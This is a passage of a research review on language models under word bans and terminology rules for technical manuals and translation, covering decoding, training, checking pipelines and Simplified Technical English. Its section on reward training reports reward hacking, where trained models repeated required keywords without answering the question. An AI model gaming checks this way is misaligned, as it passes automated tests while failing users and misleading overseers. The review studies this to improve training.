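Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering also compared the answers. Their ratings of comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the model judges' figures. Ratings of information fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as ratings of concision and readability, so the raters weren't only reacting to style. They weren't told which answer was restricted, although prose without "the" is easy to spot. They also rated the restricted answers 6% to 22% lower for correctness. Leaving things out doesn't make the rest of an answer false, so some raters may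 have marked down the answer they liked less on every criterion.

### Is it a failure of planning?

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude from three kinds of evidence that the models can write full answers under a ban but don't plan to.

#### Writing first and applying the ban afterwards

In the two-pass experiment, the model answers freely and then rewrites its answer under a ban. The team tried this with ten questions and two bans. The figures show length as a share of the unrestricted answer.

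| Ban | Passes | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | One | 51% | 9% | 46% |
| Commas | Two | 100% | 40% | 86% |
| "The" | One | 46% | 16% | 57% |
| "The" | Two | 92% | 79% | 95% |

Averaged over both bans, two passes restored the answers to between 59% and 96% of their original length. The models can therefore write long answers without these tokens, though Qwen still had trouble avoiding commas.

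The cause of the improvement is less certain, because only the rewriting prompt included an instruction to stay comprehensive. Adding that instruction to the one-pass prompt might have restored much of the length without a second pass. The experiment also counted words, so it doesn't show how many facts the second pass restored.

#### Predicting length before the answer begins

The team also trained a simple statistical model, called a probe, to predict an answer's length from the language model's internal state at the end of the prompt. They measured the probe's accuracy with R², the share of the variation in length that it explains. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than always guessing the average. The best scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.94 in five instruction-tuned models, and were highest in the models that lost the most.

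This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. Two-thirds of the prompts contained a ban, and the bans shortened the answers. A probe that detected only whether a prompt contained a ban would therefore predict length quite well, and it would predict best in the models whose answers shrank most.

Other work shows that models do encode some information about length in advance. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, predicted response length from the internal states of four instruction-tuned models given ordinary requests, and *LARFT* (2026) reports a similar result at the first generated token. Dong and colleagues also found a weaker signal in models trained only on raw text. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found none in such models, but they used only 30 samples for them, compared with 120 for the tuned ones.

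#### Models without instruction tuning

The comparison with base models, which have learned only from raw text, is more persuasive. Under the same eight bans, the average rating for the base versions rose by 7% for Qwen and fell by 8% for Llama and 11% for Mistral. For the tuned versions, it fell by 48%, 26% and 17% respectively. For the five linking words, the base models' ratings changed by between −6% and +1%.

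The difference between base and tuned models varies by model family. Banning "the" lowered the ratings of the base versions of Llama and Mistral by 23% and 24%, about as much as those of the tuned versions. The base models also started from much lower ratings, around 6 out of 10, so they had less to lose. Instruction tuning seems to cause much of the effect, especially in Qwen, but the evidence doesn't show which internal process is responsible.

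### What a judge misses when it sees one answer

A company that uses a model to check its documents may not notice the loss. When GPT-4o mini rated Llama's answers one at a time, quality dropped by only 3.5% on average. When it compared the restricted and unrestricted answers side by side, the drop was 23.4%. For the ban on linking words, the drops were 0.5% and 19.1%.

A short answer can be accurate and well written without showing what it leaves out. But the two tests also used different criteria. The single-answer score included clarity, which a short answer can easily keep. In the side-by-side test, the judge compared comprehensiveness and usefulness and was instructed to use the full scale. Some of the gap must come from these different instructions.

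Research on judging supports both sides. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored responses one at a time gave identical scores to 67% of pairs, and direct comparison revealed differences the scores didn't show. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), however, found that judges picked winners between responses whose scores barely differed, and often changed their pick when they repeated the comparison. Such random choices can't explain why Llama's unrestricted answers won 97.5% of comparisons, but a consistent preference for longer answers could.

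A judge checking a manual for omissions needs the source text or a list of the required steps and warnings. Without either, it can only assess what the manual includes.

### Rules that companies really use

Companies rarely ban commas, so the team also tested four realistic rules on two of the models. The table shows how much comprehensiveness ratings fell, with GPT-4o again comparing the answers.

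| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a strictly professional tone | 12.6% | 20.2% |
| Don't open with a phrase such as "Certainly!" | 17.6% | 40.4% |
| Hedge claims with words such as "may" | 26.4% | 26.8% |
| Use plain language without jargon | 33.1% | 50.1% |

The ban on opening phrases shortened Qwen's answers from 448 words to 113. The team suggests that the opening phrase normally triggers the template for a detailed answer. But the rule also required the model to start directly with the substance, which could be read as a request to be brief.

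The plain-language rule is the closest to a controlled language, but its result is the hardest to interpret because part of the loss is intended. As the team acknowledges, removing jargon is meant to remove some technical detail. A standard such as STE partly avoids this problem by letting writers keep the technical names they need.

### Would newer models do better?

All seven models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the leading models of 2026. Vasileva tested some of those newer models under bans, but measured only whether their essays followed the rules. *Don't Say It!* (2026), which asks models to describe words without using banned terms, as in the game Taboo, includes small open models such as Gemma 3 4B.

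Research on output formats gives some reason for optimism. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer in machine-readable formats such as JSON. Accuracy on reasoning problems fell on average in all six open models, but hardly at all in Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

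Neither result is conclusive for manuals. The only closed model in Lee and colleagues' writing test was the older GPT-5 nano, and its quality score fell by 4.8 points when it had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for documents. Writing freely and converting the text afterwards reduced the loss to 1.5 points. When the model reasoned before writing in LaTeX, the loss rose to 7.9 points. Many current models reason by default, so it would be worth testing how reasoning affects quality under word bans too.

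Rules can also interfere with a task they ought not to affect. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, took problems that a model had solved and added five rules that its correct answer already met, including one about keywords. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91.4% of these problems again, while models with 32 to 72 billion parameters solved 65% to 82%. The rules did not cause all the failures, because a model can get a problem right once and wrong the next time. When the team reworded maths problems to make them longer, without adding rules, six models solved 93% to 98% of them again, compared with about 87% to 91% with the rules. The rules therefore lowered the share of maths problems solved again by roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

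*SciMIF* (2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B, were generally less accurate on science questions when the prompt added further requirements. It doesn't report how much explanation the models left out.

### A missing step in the pump procedure

An explanation of vaccines can still be useful if it loses a detail, but a maintenance procedure may not be. The invented pump procedure below appears in full, then as a model might shorten it.

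| Full procedure | Shortened procedure |
|---|---|
| WARNING: The pump casing holds hot liquid. Let the pump cool before you open the casing. | WARNING: The pump casing holds hot liquid. |
| Stop the pump. | Stop the pump. |
| Close the isolation valve. | Close the isolation valve. |
| Lock the isolation valve. | |
| Drain the casing. | |
| Open the casing. | Open the casing. |

The shortened version passes every terminology check. It avoids "shut-off valve", uses the approved name, contains "WARNING" and doesn't misuse "isolate", since the word never appears. But a mechanic who follows it opens a casing full of hot liquid behind an unlocked valve. *How2Everything* (2026), which provides a rubric for judging how-to procedures, treats the complete omission of an essential step as a critical failure, but a terminology checker has no category for it.

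In *Improving the Understandability of Clinical Guidelines*, Jones, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi (2026) found frequent losses when GPT-4 rewrote 20 British hospital guides to preparing and giving injectable medicines, although the prompts asked for clearer wording and told the model not to change the content. Rewriting should be safer than writing from scratch, because the source fixes the content, and the WMT translation tests showed little conflict between required terms and quality.

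Three intensive care pharmacists compared the versions, and at least one of them found a clinically relevant omission in 30 of the 153 subsections (20%). Some subsections had lost all their content. In other places GPT-4 had weakened a safety warning, changed "hypotension" to "hypertension", or changed "mg/mL" to "mg". It hadn't altered any drug names, so checking only those would have missed these errors. The new versions still scored high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1.

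GPT-4 is an old model, and the study had no version rewritten without the clarity rules, so it can't show that those rules caused the omissions. It does show that omissions are hard to catch. The pharmacists more often found the new versions easier to understand than the originals, though they noted that the text was sometimes more concise because information was missing. Of the 30 subsections with omissions, each pharmacist flagged 18 on average, and only 8 were flagged by all three. The pharmacists may have partly disagreed about what was clinically relevant, but a hospital with one reviewer could easily have published a guide with a gap that another pharmacist would have noticed.

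## How can terminology be enforced, and how surely?

Computers could keep to mandated terminology long before language models existed. In the early 1990s, the University of Edinburgh and several companies built IDAS, a program that wrote short help texts about machines for testing circuit boards. It took facts about the machine from a database, planned a sentence, and built it with a hand-written grammar and a fixed list of words, called a lexicon (Reiter, Mellish and Levine, 1995, *Automatic Generation of Technical Documentation*). A typical result was "It is a black locking lever."

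A program that generates text from a lexicon can't write a word outside it, except in ready-made text that people typed in. To make the program follow Simplified English, its developers leave out the unapproved words and sentence forms. The edition of the time forbade "Test the power supply" and required "Do a test on the power supply". Human writers found the required wording unnatural, but that doesn't affect a program. The approach can also enforce definitions. If "isolate" is linked only to the action of closing a valve and locking it, the program can't use the word for just one of those steps. The program can also print a warning when the database lacks information that a standard requires.

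This guarantee is inferred from the system's design, since the IDAS project gave writing standards no priority and never tested conformance. It also took a lot of work, as one person needed two weeks to describe a bicycle with about 50 parts. To save such work, IDAS accepted fragments of ordinary text, such as "Remove any connections to the board", but Reiter and colleagues note that conformance can't be guaranteed in those fragments. The companies seemed unlikely to put the generator into their products because its benefits didn't justify the extra cost.

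A language model needs no such database, but its vocabulary is open. Software can close part of that vocabulary while the model writes.

### Blocking words during generation

Constrained decoding bans a single-token word in four steps, which the software repeats at every position in the text:

1. The model calculates its logits as usual.
2. The software changes the banned token's logit to minus infinity.
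3. The softmax gives the banned token a probability of exactly zero, because exp(−∞) is 0.
4. The software picks the next token from those that remain.

Blocking a token shifts its probability to the remaining tokens. Suppose again that the pump procedure has reached "Close the" and that only three tokens can follow. The first column of numbers uses the same invented logits as before.

| Next token | No rules | "Shut" blocked | "Shut" blocked and rules in the prompt |
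|---|---|---|---|
| "shut" | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| "isolation" | 24% | 73% | 95% |
| "discharge" | 9% | 27% | 5% |

Blocking "shut" tripled the chance that the mechanic closes the discharge valve, which is a different part. The softmax divides the freed 67% among the other tokens in proportion to their existing probabilities, regardless of meaning. All 67% should have gone to "isolation", because "shut-off valve" and "isolation valve" name the same part. Blocking works better when the prompt also contains the rules, because the model then already favours the approved name and blocking only removes the remaining risk.

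#### Words made of several tokens

A name like "shut-off valve" has no single token to block. The software could wait until the model has written "shut" and then block "-off", but by then it is hard to finish the sentence well.

Suppose "-off" follows "Close the shut" 98% of the time. Only 2% of the texts that begin with "Close the shut" would then be acceptable, so among all acceptable texts, "shut" should follow "Close the" about 4% of the time. Blocking "-off" leaves the probability of "shut" at 67%, because the block comes one token too late, and the model then has to continue with something like "Close the shut valve". This is a second kind of distortion, since blocking one token at a time doesn't produce acceptable texts in proportion to the probabilities the model gives them.

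A ban can also fail to block a word, because many vocabularies have separate tokens for the word with a capital letter or a space in front, and a model can often spell it from smaller pieces. Blocking every possible piece can also block permitted words. *Don't Say It!*, the study based on the game Taboo, tried this in Italian by blocking any token that was the beginning of a banned word's stem, or that began with the stem. One card banned the exclamation "per la miseria", which contains "per" ("for") and "la" ("the"), so the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. It blocked an average of 469 tokens per card, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000.

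Backtracking avoids most of this. Each time the model completes a word, the software compares the word's stem with the banned stems. If they match, the software deletes the word and blocks its first token at that position only, so "Per" and "la" remain available everywhere else. The model then continues from there. The same method could handle "shut-off valve" if the software checked whole phrases, though it would sometimes have to discard and regenerate several tokens.

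#### Forcing a required word

The opposite task is to make sure a word appears. Hokamp and Liu published grid beam search for this in 2017. Ordinary beam search keeps a small set of partial texts, extends each by one token, and retains the most likely results. Grid beam search keeps a separate set for each number of required tokens already placed. At each step, it can extend a partial text with a freely chosen token, the first token of a required phrase, or the next token of a phrase already begun. It accepts a finished text only if the text contains every required token.

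Forcing required tokens into the output can guarantee that "WARNING" appears in a procedure, but not that it appears before the step that opens the hot casing. The computation also grows with the number of required tokens. *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task* (Liu, Qader and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as computationally intensive and sometimes harmful to translation quality, because they force the terms in even when the sentence suffers.

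Blocking or forcing tokens cannot ensure that a model uses a term as defined. If "isolate" is defined to include locking the valve, a procedure could still use the word for steps that leave the valve unlocked, and the software would find no banned token.

### A test with Taboo cards

*Don't Say It!* compares blocking with other methods in the game Taboo, where a player describes a target word for others to guess without using the forbidden words on the card. The study used 194 Italian cards and two models with downloadable weights, Google's Gemma 3 4B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the second with and without written reasoning. Descriptions could have up to 30 words and failed if they contained a forbidden word, a word with the same root, or the target word itself.

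Besides prompting and the two kinds of blocking, the team tried steering, which changes the model's internal state. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks that state into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. For each forbidden word, they gave Gemma a short sentence containing it and noted which feature was most active. While Gemma wrote its description, they pushed its state away from those features. The steered model's prompt didn't mention the forbidden words.

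The last column shows how often the first token of the target word was among Gemma's ten most probable next tokens, given the description.

| Model | Method | Complied | Gave away the target | Target in Gemma's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | No ban | 34.0% | 1.5% | 24.7% |
| | Prompt | 91.2% | 1.5% | 11.3% |
| | Fixed list of blocked tokens | 98.5% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| | Backtracking | 96.4% | 3.6% | 17.0% |
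| | Steering | 55.7% | 1.0% | 21.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b without reasoning | No ban | 24.7% | 12.9% | 17.5% |
| | Prompt | 72.2% | 3.1% | 18.6% |
| | Fixed list of blocked tokens | 82.5% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| | Backtracking | 82.0% | 17.5% | 24.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b with reasoning | No ban | 34.0% | 4.1% | 21.6% |
| | Prompt | 97.4% | 2.1% | 16.5% |
| | Fixed list of blocked tokens | 92.3% | 7.7% | 19.6% |
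| | Backtracking | 87.1% | 12.4% | 20.6% |

With the fixed list, no forbidden word appeared in any description, as expected from the arithmetic. With backtracking, gpt-oss-20b still produced a few, about three in 194 with reasoning, so the guarantee depends on how well the software recognises the words.

Yet gpt-oss-20b with reasoning complied less often under blocking than with a prompt alone, because it gave away the target more often. The target was neither on the blocked list nor prohibited in the prompt. With the most natural words blocked, the model used another word that it shouldn't have. Similarly, a model writing a manual might use "stop valve", which is also wrong, when "shut-off valve" is blocked.

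#### Were the descriptions still useful?

For Gemma, blocked descriptions were easier to guess than prompted ones. The team suggests that a prompted model becomes overcautious and vague, while a blocked one has to find a precise paraphrase. The results for gpt-oss-20b are harder to interpret, because a description that contains the target is easy to guess. Without reasoning, the model's share of guessable descriptions rose by about six percentage points under blocking, while the share that leaked the target rose by about fourteen.

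People guessed 38% of the targets from blocked descriptions, 31% from steered ones and 23% from prompted ones. These percentages fit 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 guesses, and with so few guesses the differences could be due to chance. All three are far below the 85% to 95% people guessed when other people had prepared or improvised the descriptions.

Blocking and steering also damaged some of the text. About 6% of the blocked descriptions and 45% of the steered ones switched into another language, while none of the prompted ones did. Under blocking, Gemma described semolina as a small drop of liquid, often salty, like a tear. Blocking certain strings of letters doesn't stop the model from using a foreign word or writing about something else, so a company that blocks tokens still has to read the output.

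Steering produced higher compliance than the unrestricted model's 34%, but much lower compliance than a simple instruction did. A feature that responds to a word doesn't necessarily control whether the model writes it.

### Training a model to follow rules

Blocking requires control over the model's logits, which providers of commercial models may not offer. Training changes the model itself, so it works wherever the model runs, but it only makes violations less likely.

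#### Rewards for rules that a program can check

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes several responses to the same prompt, a program checks which rules each one follows, and training makes the better responses more likely. The main question is whether the model learns to follow rules in general or only those it practised.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new types of rule for a test called IFBench and kept them out of training. They trained a version of Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter open model, on 29 other new types and the 25 types from the older test IFEval. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, and its score on IFEval's keyword rules from 79.3 to 95.4. Its IFBench score rose from 25.5 to 44.6. Training therefore also helped with unfamiliar rules, but the model still broke more than half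 of them.

Training on the relevant kind of rule matters too. When the team removed one category of rule at a time from the training data, removing keyword or length rules lowered IFEval scores the most. *VerIF* (2025), however, trained on five types of rule, including keywords, and reports gains on most of IFEval's other types, though the trained types improved more.

The reward's weakness is that a program that looks for keywords doesn't check whether the response makes sense. One prompt from Pyatkin and colleagues asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and required the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The trained model kept repeating those five words and never answered the question. Adding a second reward for good answers restored most of the lost quality on a general chat test, but the IFBench score fell back to 30.

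In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied reward training in five versions of small models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The training raised average compliance on IFBench from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of how well the responses answered the request fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

The training didn't reliably help with vocabulary either. On ComplexBench, a test that uses written criteria instead of simple programs, it lowered Qwen3 4B's score for rules about words from 64.1 to 58.8, and Qwen3 1.7B's from 57.5 to 49.7. The training data included keyword rules, so a model can get better at passing keyword checks while getting worse at following other instructions about words.

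Yoon and colleagues' remedy is to reward a response only as far as it still resembles an answer to the request. They use ℓ, the average log-probability per token that the original model gives the response when the prompt contains the request without the rules. If v is the share of rules kept, the reward is

- v, if ℓ < ℓ₀
- v + 0.1, if ℓ₀ ≤ ℓ ≤ ℓ₁ and at least one rule is kept
- 0, if ℓ > ℓ₁

Here ℓ₀ is the value for the original model's answer to the request with the rules, and ℓ₁ is the value for its answer without them. A string of keywords is an unlikely answer to a question about flowers, so it has a low ℓ and earns no bonus. The reward needs an upper limit because very repetitive text is also very predictable. With this reward, compliance rose to only 34.6%, but the quality rating stayed at 4.6. The extra ten points of compliance under the ordinary reward may therefore have come largely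 from worse answers.

#### Rewards for glossary terms

Lingua Custodia, a French company, applied the same kind of training to translation. Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned two 4-billion-parameter models on translations with glossaries, then trained them with two equally weighted rewards:

- the number of glossary terms whose required translation appears in the output, divided by the number of terms in the glossary
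- the translation's similarity to a human one, on a scale from 0 to 1

The table averages results over German, Spanish and Russian, with quality scores from CometKiwi. Only exact matches count, so a correct term with a different ending is scored as a miss.

| Model | Term accuracy before | Term accuracy after | CometKiwi before | CometKiwi after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 50.2% | 62.7% | 0.804 | 0.736 |
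| Gemma 3 4B | 50.1% | 59.2% | 0.801 | 0.797 |

Most of the gain came from the reward stage. Gemma's quality score hardly changed, while Qwen's fell considerably. CometKiwi can give a translation a lower score for using a prescribed term, as Liao and Melero found with the Polish boot lids, so part of the fall may be spurious. But Qwen's score also fell, from 0.809 to 0.790, when the prompt had no glossary, which suggests that the training made it slightly worse at translation in general.

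The first reward is also easy to satisfy, because one correct mention of a term is enough for a full score. A reward for manuals would have to depend on every mention.

#### Preference pairs with decoys

Cohere trained its translation model on pairs of translations, one better and one worse. *North Small Translate* describes how the company built the pairs that teach terminology. For each document, a language model picked out the named entities, such as product names, and produced a different but equally valid translation of each. It then rewrote the reference translation with the new names. The glossary in the prompt listed these names, so the rewritten text became the better translation and the original the worse one. Since the two texts differed only in the names, the model could learn only to follow the glossary from the pair.

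This resembles SalamandraTA's hard examples because the required terms differ from those in the existing translation. But a model could also succeed by copying every glossary entry into its output. Cohere therefore added decoy entries for half of the documents. These were on the same subject, but their source words didn't occur in the text. Cohere also warned in the prompt that some entries might be irrelevant. A company glossary with hundreds of entries likewise contains many that don't apply to any given page.

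The finished model used 89.7% of the required terms in the WMT25 tests, compared with 68.7% for Command A+, Cohere's general model built on the same foundation. However, the paper doesn't separate the effect of these pairs from that of the other training. Gemma 4 31B, a general-purpose model, scored higher, at 92.1%.

### Checking and repairing the text

The remaining approach leaves the model alone and checks what it has written:

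1. The model writes a draft.
2. Software searches the draft for banned words, missing required words and known wrong names.
3. The software replaces a wrong name itself, or tells the model which sentence breaks which rule and asks for a correction.
4. The software checks the new draft, because a correction can introduce another violation.
5. If the draft still fails after a set number of rounds, it goes to a person.

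If the company publishes only texts that pass, it can be certain that they contain no banned word the software recognises, however well the model follows the rules. If the model follows them less well, more drafts go to people. Two-pass experiments on response length suggest that applying a ban in the second pass may also preserve more of the content than applying it from the start. But Vasileva found that a model correcting its own draft followed only one or two more rules, so drafts that break many rules may never pass.

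Automatic replacement needs care. For example, changing every "shut-off valve" to "isolation valve" is wrong where the text quotes the label on a part or where the term refers to a different valve.

#### A translation pipeline with a reviewer

*Multi-Agent Orchestration for Terminology-Constrained Machine Translation in Industrial Localization* (Di Rosa, 2026) describes AIDAterm, a commercial system in which language models do most of the checking. One model analyses the subject and style, a second translates, a third edits, and a fourth reviews the result. All four use the glossary. Di Rosa, who works for the company that built the system, tested six versions of it on the WMT25 sentences.

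| Version | Term accuracy | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 93.9% | 74.7 |
| With a stern instruction to use the terms | 97.5% | 75.1 |
| With the stern instruction and a reviewer set to maximum reasoning | 99.4% | 75.0 |
| Basic version without the analysis | 95.1% | 74.5 |
| Basic version with the terms for many sentences in one list | 71.5% | 71.4 |
| Basic version with older models | 98.4% | 74.3 |
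| o3-term-guide, a single model | 99.1% | 71.0 |

Di Rosa's results for terminology don't support the paper's conclusion that the arrangement of models matters more than the models themselves, though that conclusion is plausible for general quality. The basic arrangement had lower term accuracy than o3-term-guide, and the best one was only 0.3 points ahead. In the closest comparison, GPT-5 working alone from one combined list used about 1.6 percentage points more of the required terms than the four-model version. The stern instruction, which takes almost no effort to add, raised the result by 3.6 points.

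The combined list harmed results the most. Di Rosa suspects that the models removed entries that looked like duplicates or conflicts, leaving some sentences without their terms. That version was also the most consistent of the six. Because the test gives each sentence its own glossary, a model that uses one translation throughout a batch could lose marks for consistency that a manual would require. Even so, a company that gives a model one long glossary should check that the model doesn't drop entries.

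High term accuracy also doesn't make a text ready to publish. In a separate trial, the company's system translated 4,418 segments of specialised scientific and engineering text into Polish, and the first human translator left only 42.4% of them unchanged.

An editing step can lose required terms. *North Small Translate* has an optional mode in which the model corrects errors in its own draft. Using this mode raised general translation quality but lowered term success from 89.7% to 87.9%. A search for the required terms should therefore come after the last edit.

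#### What a count of matches misses

A checker can only test the mentions it finds. In the scientific papers and talks that Dahan and colleagues studied, searching for the exact glossary forms found about 62% of the mentions of glossary concepts. Including inflected forms raised this to 82–87%. The rest were shortened names, abbreviations and synonyms that nobody had listed. Terms in a controlled manual should vary less, but any wrong names would be among the mentions that such a search misses.

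A mismatch isn't always an error either. In one paper about speech, the glossary required "tonie" as the French for "pitch". Over 14 mentions, the human translator used "hauteur" and "mélodique", which both suited the context but would lower the translation's score in a count of matches. The choice of measure can also change which translation scores best. In the written papers, the human translation came first on a consistency measure that required the glossary's form, while Llama 3.1 8B came first on two measures based only on repetition.

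*TermJudge* tries to solve this by having GPT-4.1 mini decide whether each mismatch is an error or a legitimate variation. When the model judged all 3,373 mentions of geoscience terms that experts had labelled, it found 61% of the errors, and 63% of the mentions it flagged were errors. It accepted 40 of 65 invented terms, which were word-for-word translations that specialists don't use, and in one case it described the term as established in the field. It did better on translations that added, omitted or garbled content, flagging 215 of 227.

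A model judge that misses four in ten errors shouldn't be the only check on what a company publishes. It is more useful for cases that matching can't settle, such as unlisted names and missing conditions, as long as a person reviews the mismatches it accepts. For listed words, a text search is cheaper and involves no judgment about synonyms.

### The methods compared

In the table, "guaranteed" means a violation can't occur within the method's limits. Blocking and matching cover only the word forms that the software recognises, and the guarantee for matching also depends on the company holding back every text that fails. A rule-based generator's guarantee holds only if its database is correct and it uses no ready-made text. "Improved" means violations become less likely, sometimes only slightly. "Unaffected" means the method doesn't act directly on that kind of rule.

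| Method | Banned word | Required word | Prescribed term | Stipulated definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based generator | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Matching and repair by software | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Improved | Unaffected |
| Blocking tokens | Guaranteed | Unaffected | Improved | Unaffected |
| Forcing words | Unaffected | Guaranteed | Improved | Unaffected |
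| Rules and definitions in the prompt | Improved | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Review by a second model | Improved | Improved | Improved | Improved |
| Reward or preference training | Improved | Improved | Improved | Unaffected |
| Steering internal features | Improved | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |

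## Can models be relied on for terminology in safety-critical documents?

STEMG, the group that maintains Simplified Technical English (STE), published its position on AI in June 2026. It accepts that writers already use language models extensively to draft, translate and manage technical content, and it sees potential gains in speed and in consistency between languages. It also warns that models can weaken control over terminology, introduce unnoticed errors, and make content harder to trace to its source. It recommends "supportive use only", meaning that a model may assist an author but not replace one. STEMG also says that the human author or organization remains responsible for the text, and that companies should disclose when a document contains AI-assisted content.

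The white paper says that automatic checks for STE vary in accuracy, but it gives no error rates. It recommends developing benchmarks for STE writing and translation. Two of the group's representatives had already helped with one in 2024.

### Tests on Simplified Technical English

*SpeciaLex* (Imperial and Tayyar Madabushi, 2024) tested 15 models on words from the 2017 edition of the STE dictionary. Each prompt included five worked examples and the rule for the word being tested. The table gives scores for GPT-4o, the best model overall.

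| Task | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a sentence uses a word as the approved part of speech | 72 | 89% |
| Check whether a sentence uses a word in its approved meaning | 64 | 94% |
| Rewrite a sentence with the approved substitute as the right part of speech | 300 | 75% |
| Rewrite a sentence with the approved substitute in the right meaning | 82 | 62% |
| Rewrite a sentence and get both right | 67 | 48% |
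| Write a new sentence and get both right | 175 | 94% |

The low rewriting scores matter because many manuals are rewritten into STE, but some of GPT-4o's failures may come from the scoring method, which relied on a part-of-speech tagger and on GPT-4 as a judge. GPT-4o scored 48% on rewriting, while BLOOM-7B, a much weaker model that did no better than guessing on the two checking tasks, scored 69%. The checking scores are more trustworthy because those questions had fixed yes-or-no answers. However, each question covered one word and supplied the rule, whereas a reviewer has to consider every word on a page.

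*Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025), a master's thesis at the aircraft maker Saab, used real maintenance texts. Nieminen fine-tuned Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Saab's documents and on answers that its technical writers had corrected. Six writers then ranked three versions of each text without knowing which came from the original model, which from the fine-tuned model, and which from a published manual or an expert.

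When the writers ranked texts by compliance with STE, the fine-tuned model came first in 9 of 18 rankings, the human version in 8 and the original model in 1. The original model sometimes replaced approved words with unapproved ones, such as "start" with "initiate" and "stop" with "terminate". Fine-tuning on a company's own texts may help a great deal, though 18 rankings are too few to separate the fine-tuned model from the human writers. A ranking doesn't measure how many errors the winning text contained, and the fine-tuned model's winning texts averaged only 3.3 out of 5.

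One output from a fine-tuned model omitted a "security step" that appeared at the start of the source text. A less obvious danger is that a model could direct a mechanic to the wrong screw by copying the source exactly. Saab's source documents sometimes number a part differently from the published manual, because the engineers used another version of the drawing.

### "Shall" and "should"

In engineering requirements, the choice of verb can decide whether a supplier has to do something. *ReqSeek* (2026) summarises the convention in the international standard ISO 29148: "shall" marks a mandatory requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission, and "will" a statement of fact or intent. A supplier is therefore bound by "The pump shall stop at 90 °C" but not by "The pump should stop at 90 °C". All of these verbs are permitted, so checking for banned words won't catch a writer's use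 of the wrong one.

In *Benchmarking and Enhancing LLMs for Rule-Intensive Review of National Standard Documents*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice such errors. They planted 7,306 errors in 488 Chinese national standards, about 15 per document. Some errors made a term inconsistent with its official definition, and others gave a clause the wrong strength of obligation. The table shows the share of errors that each of five models found, out of the 14 tested.

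| Model | All errors | Terminology | Strength of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52% | 23% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51% | 19% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41% | 26% | 32% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% | 12% | 22% |

Human reviewers found 83% of all errors in a separate sample. The scoring was strict, since a reviewer had to name the correct section, category and error type, out of 25 types. Models were better at locating a suspicious section than at identifying what was wrong with it, so the table understates how often they detected a problem. Even so, the best model correctly diagnosed only about a quarter of the terminology errors.

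Splitting the work among several specialised AI agents and adding software that scans for rule violations raised GPT-5.5's overall result from 51% to 73%. This gain probably came with many false alarms. The main results don't include a count of these, but the paper's overall score deducts up to 15% for reports that match no planted error. If the published formula and scores are right, the agents made at least 145 such reports per document on average, and the human reviewers at least 55. Some of these reports may describe real defects that the standards already had, or planted errors under the wrong label, but an editor would still have to read them all.

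A requirement can use "shall" correctly and still be unusable. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) describes a model-written requirement that a vehicle "shall be operable" in conditions including "adverse weather". The model never defined "adverse weather", so no test could settle whether a vehicle meets the requirement. The paper treats this vagueness as one of several failures in model-written engineering documents.

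The same applies when a model reads instructions. *One Step at a Time* (2026) reports that rewriting procedures raised DeepSeek V3.2's task success from 61% to 83%. The rewriting added words such as "MUST" and "SHALL", exact tools for each step, thresholds for decisions and instructions for unusual cases. In early experiments, adding the keywords alone made almost no difference.

### Aviation phrases

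Air traffic controllers use fixed phrases so that pilots don't misunderstand them. Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, had nine models play the controller for a real flight over San Francisco Bay. The pilot's side followed a transcript with 36 exchanges. GPT-5.5 then rated a selection of the models' replies from 1 to 5.

GPT-5.5 gave the models' replies average scores of about 4.1 for both handling aircraft callsigns and brevity, but only 2.1 for giving the right instruction. It rated only the replies most similar to the real controller's, which favoured the models. A human expert rated 180 of the replies about a point higher, but found the same strengths and weaknesses. The models had no radar or live traffic data, so many of their wrong instructions may reflect missing information rather than poor command of the language. Even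 so, correct phrasing doesn't show a reader or listener that the content is correct.

Of the five prompts tested, the one with the most scripted rules gave the worst results. Models given that prompt often answered "Roger" when the pilot needed a clearance, and each such reply stayed in the conversation and made another more likely. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced the models' earlier replies with the real controller's words, most of the drop in performance disappeared. The test covers a single flight, so it can't show how models would do in busier airspace.

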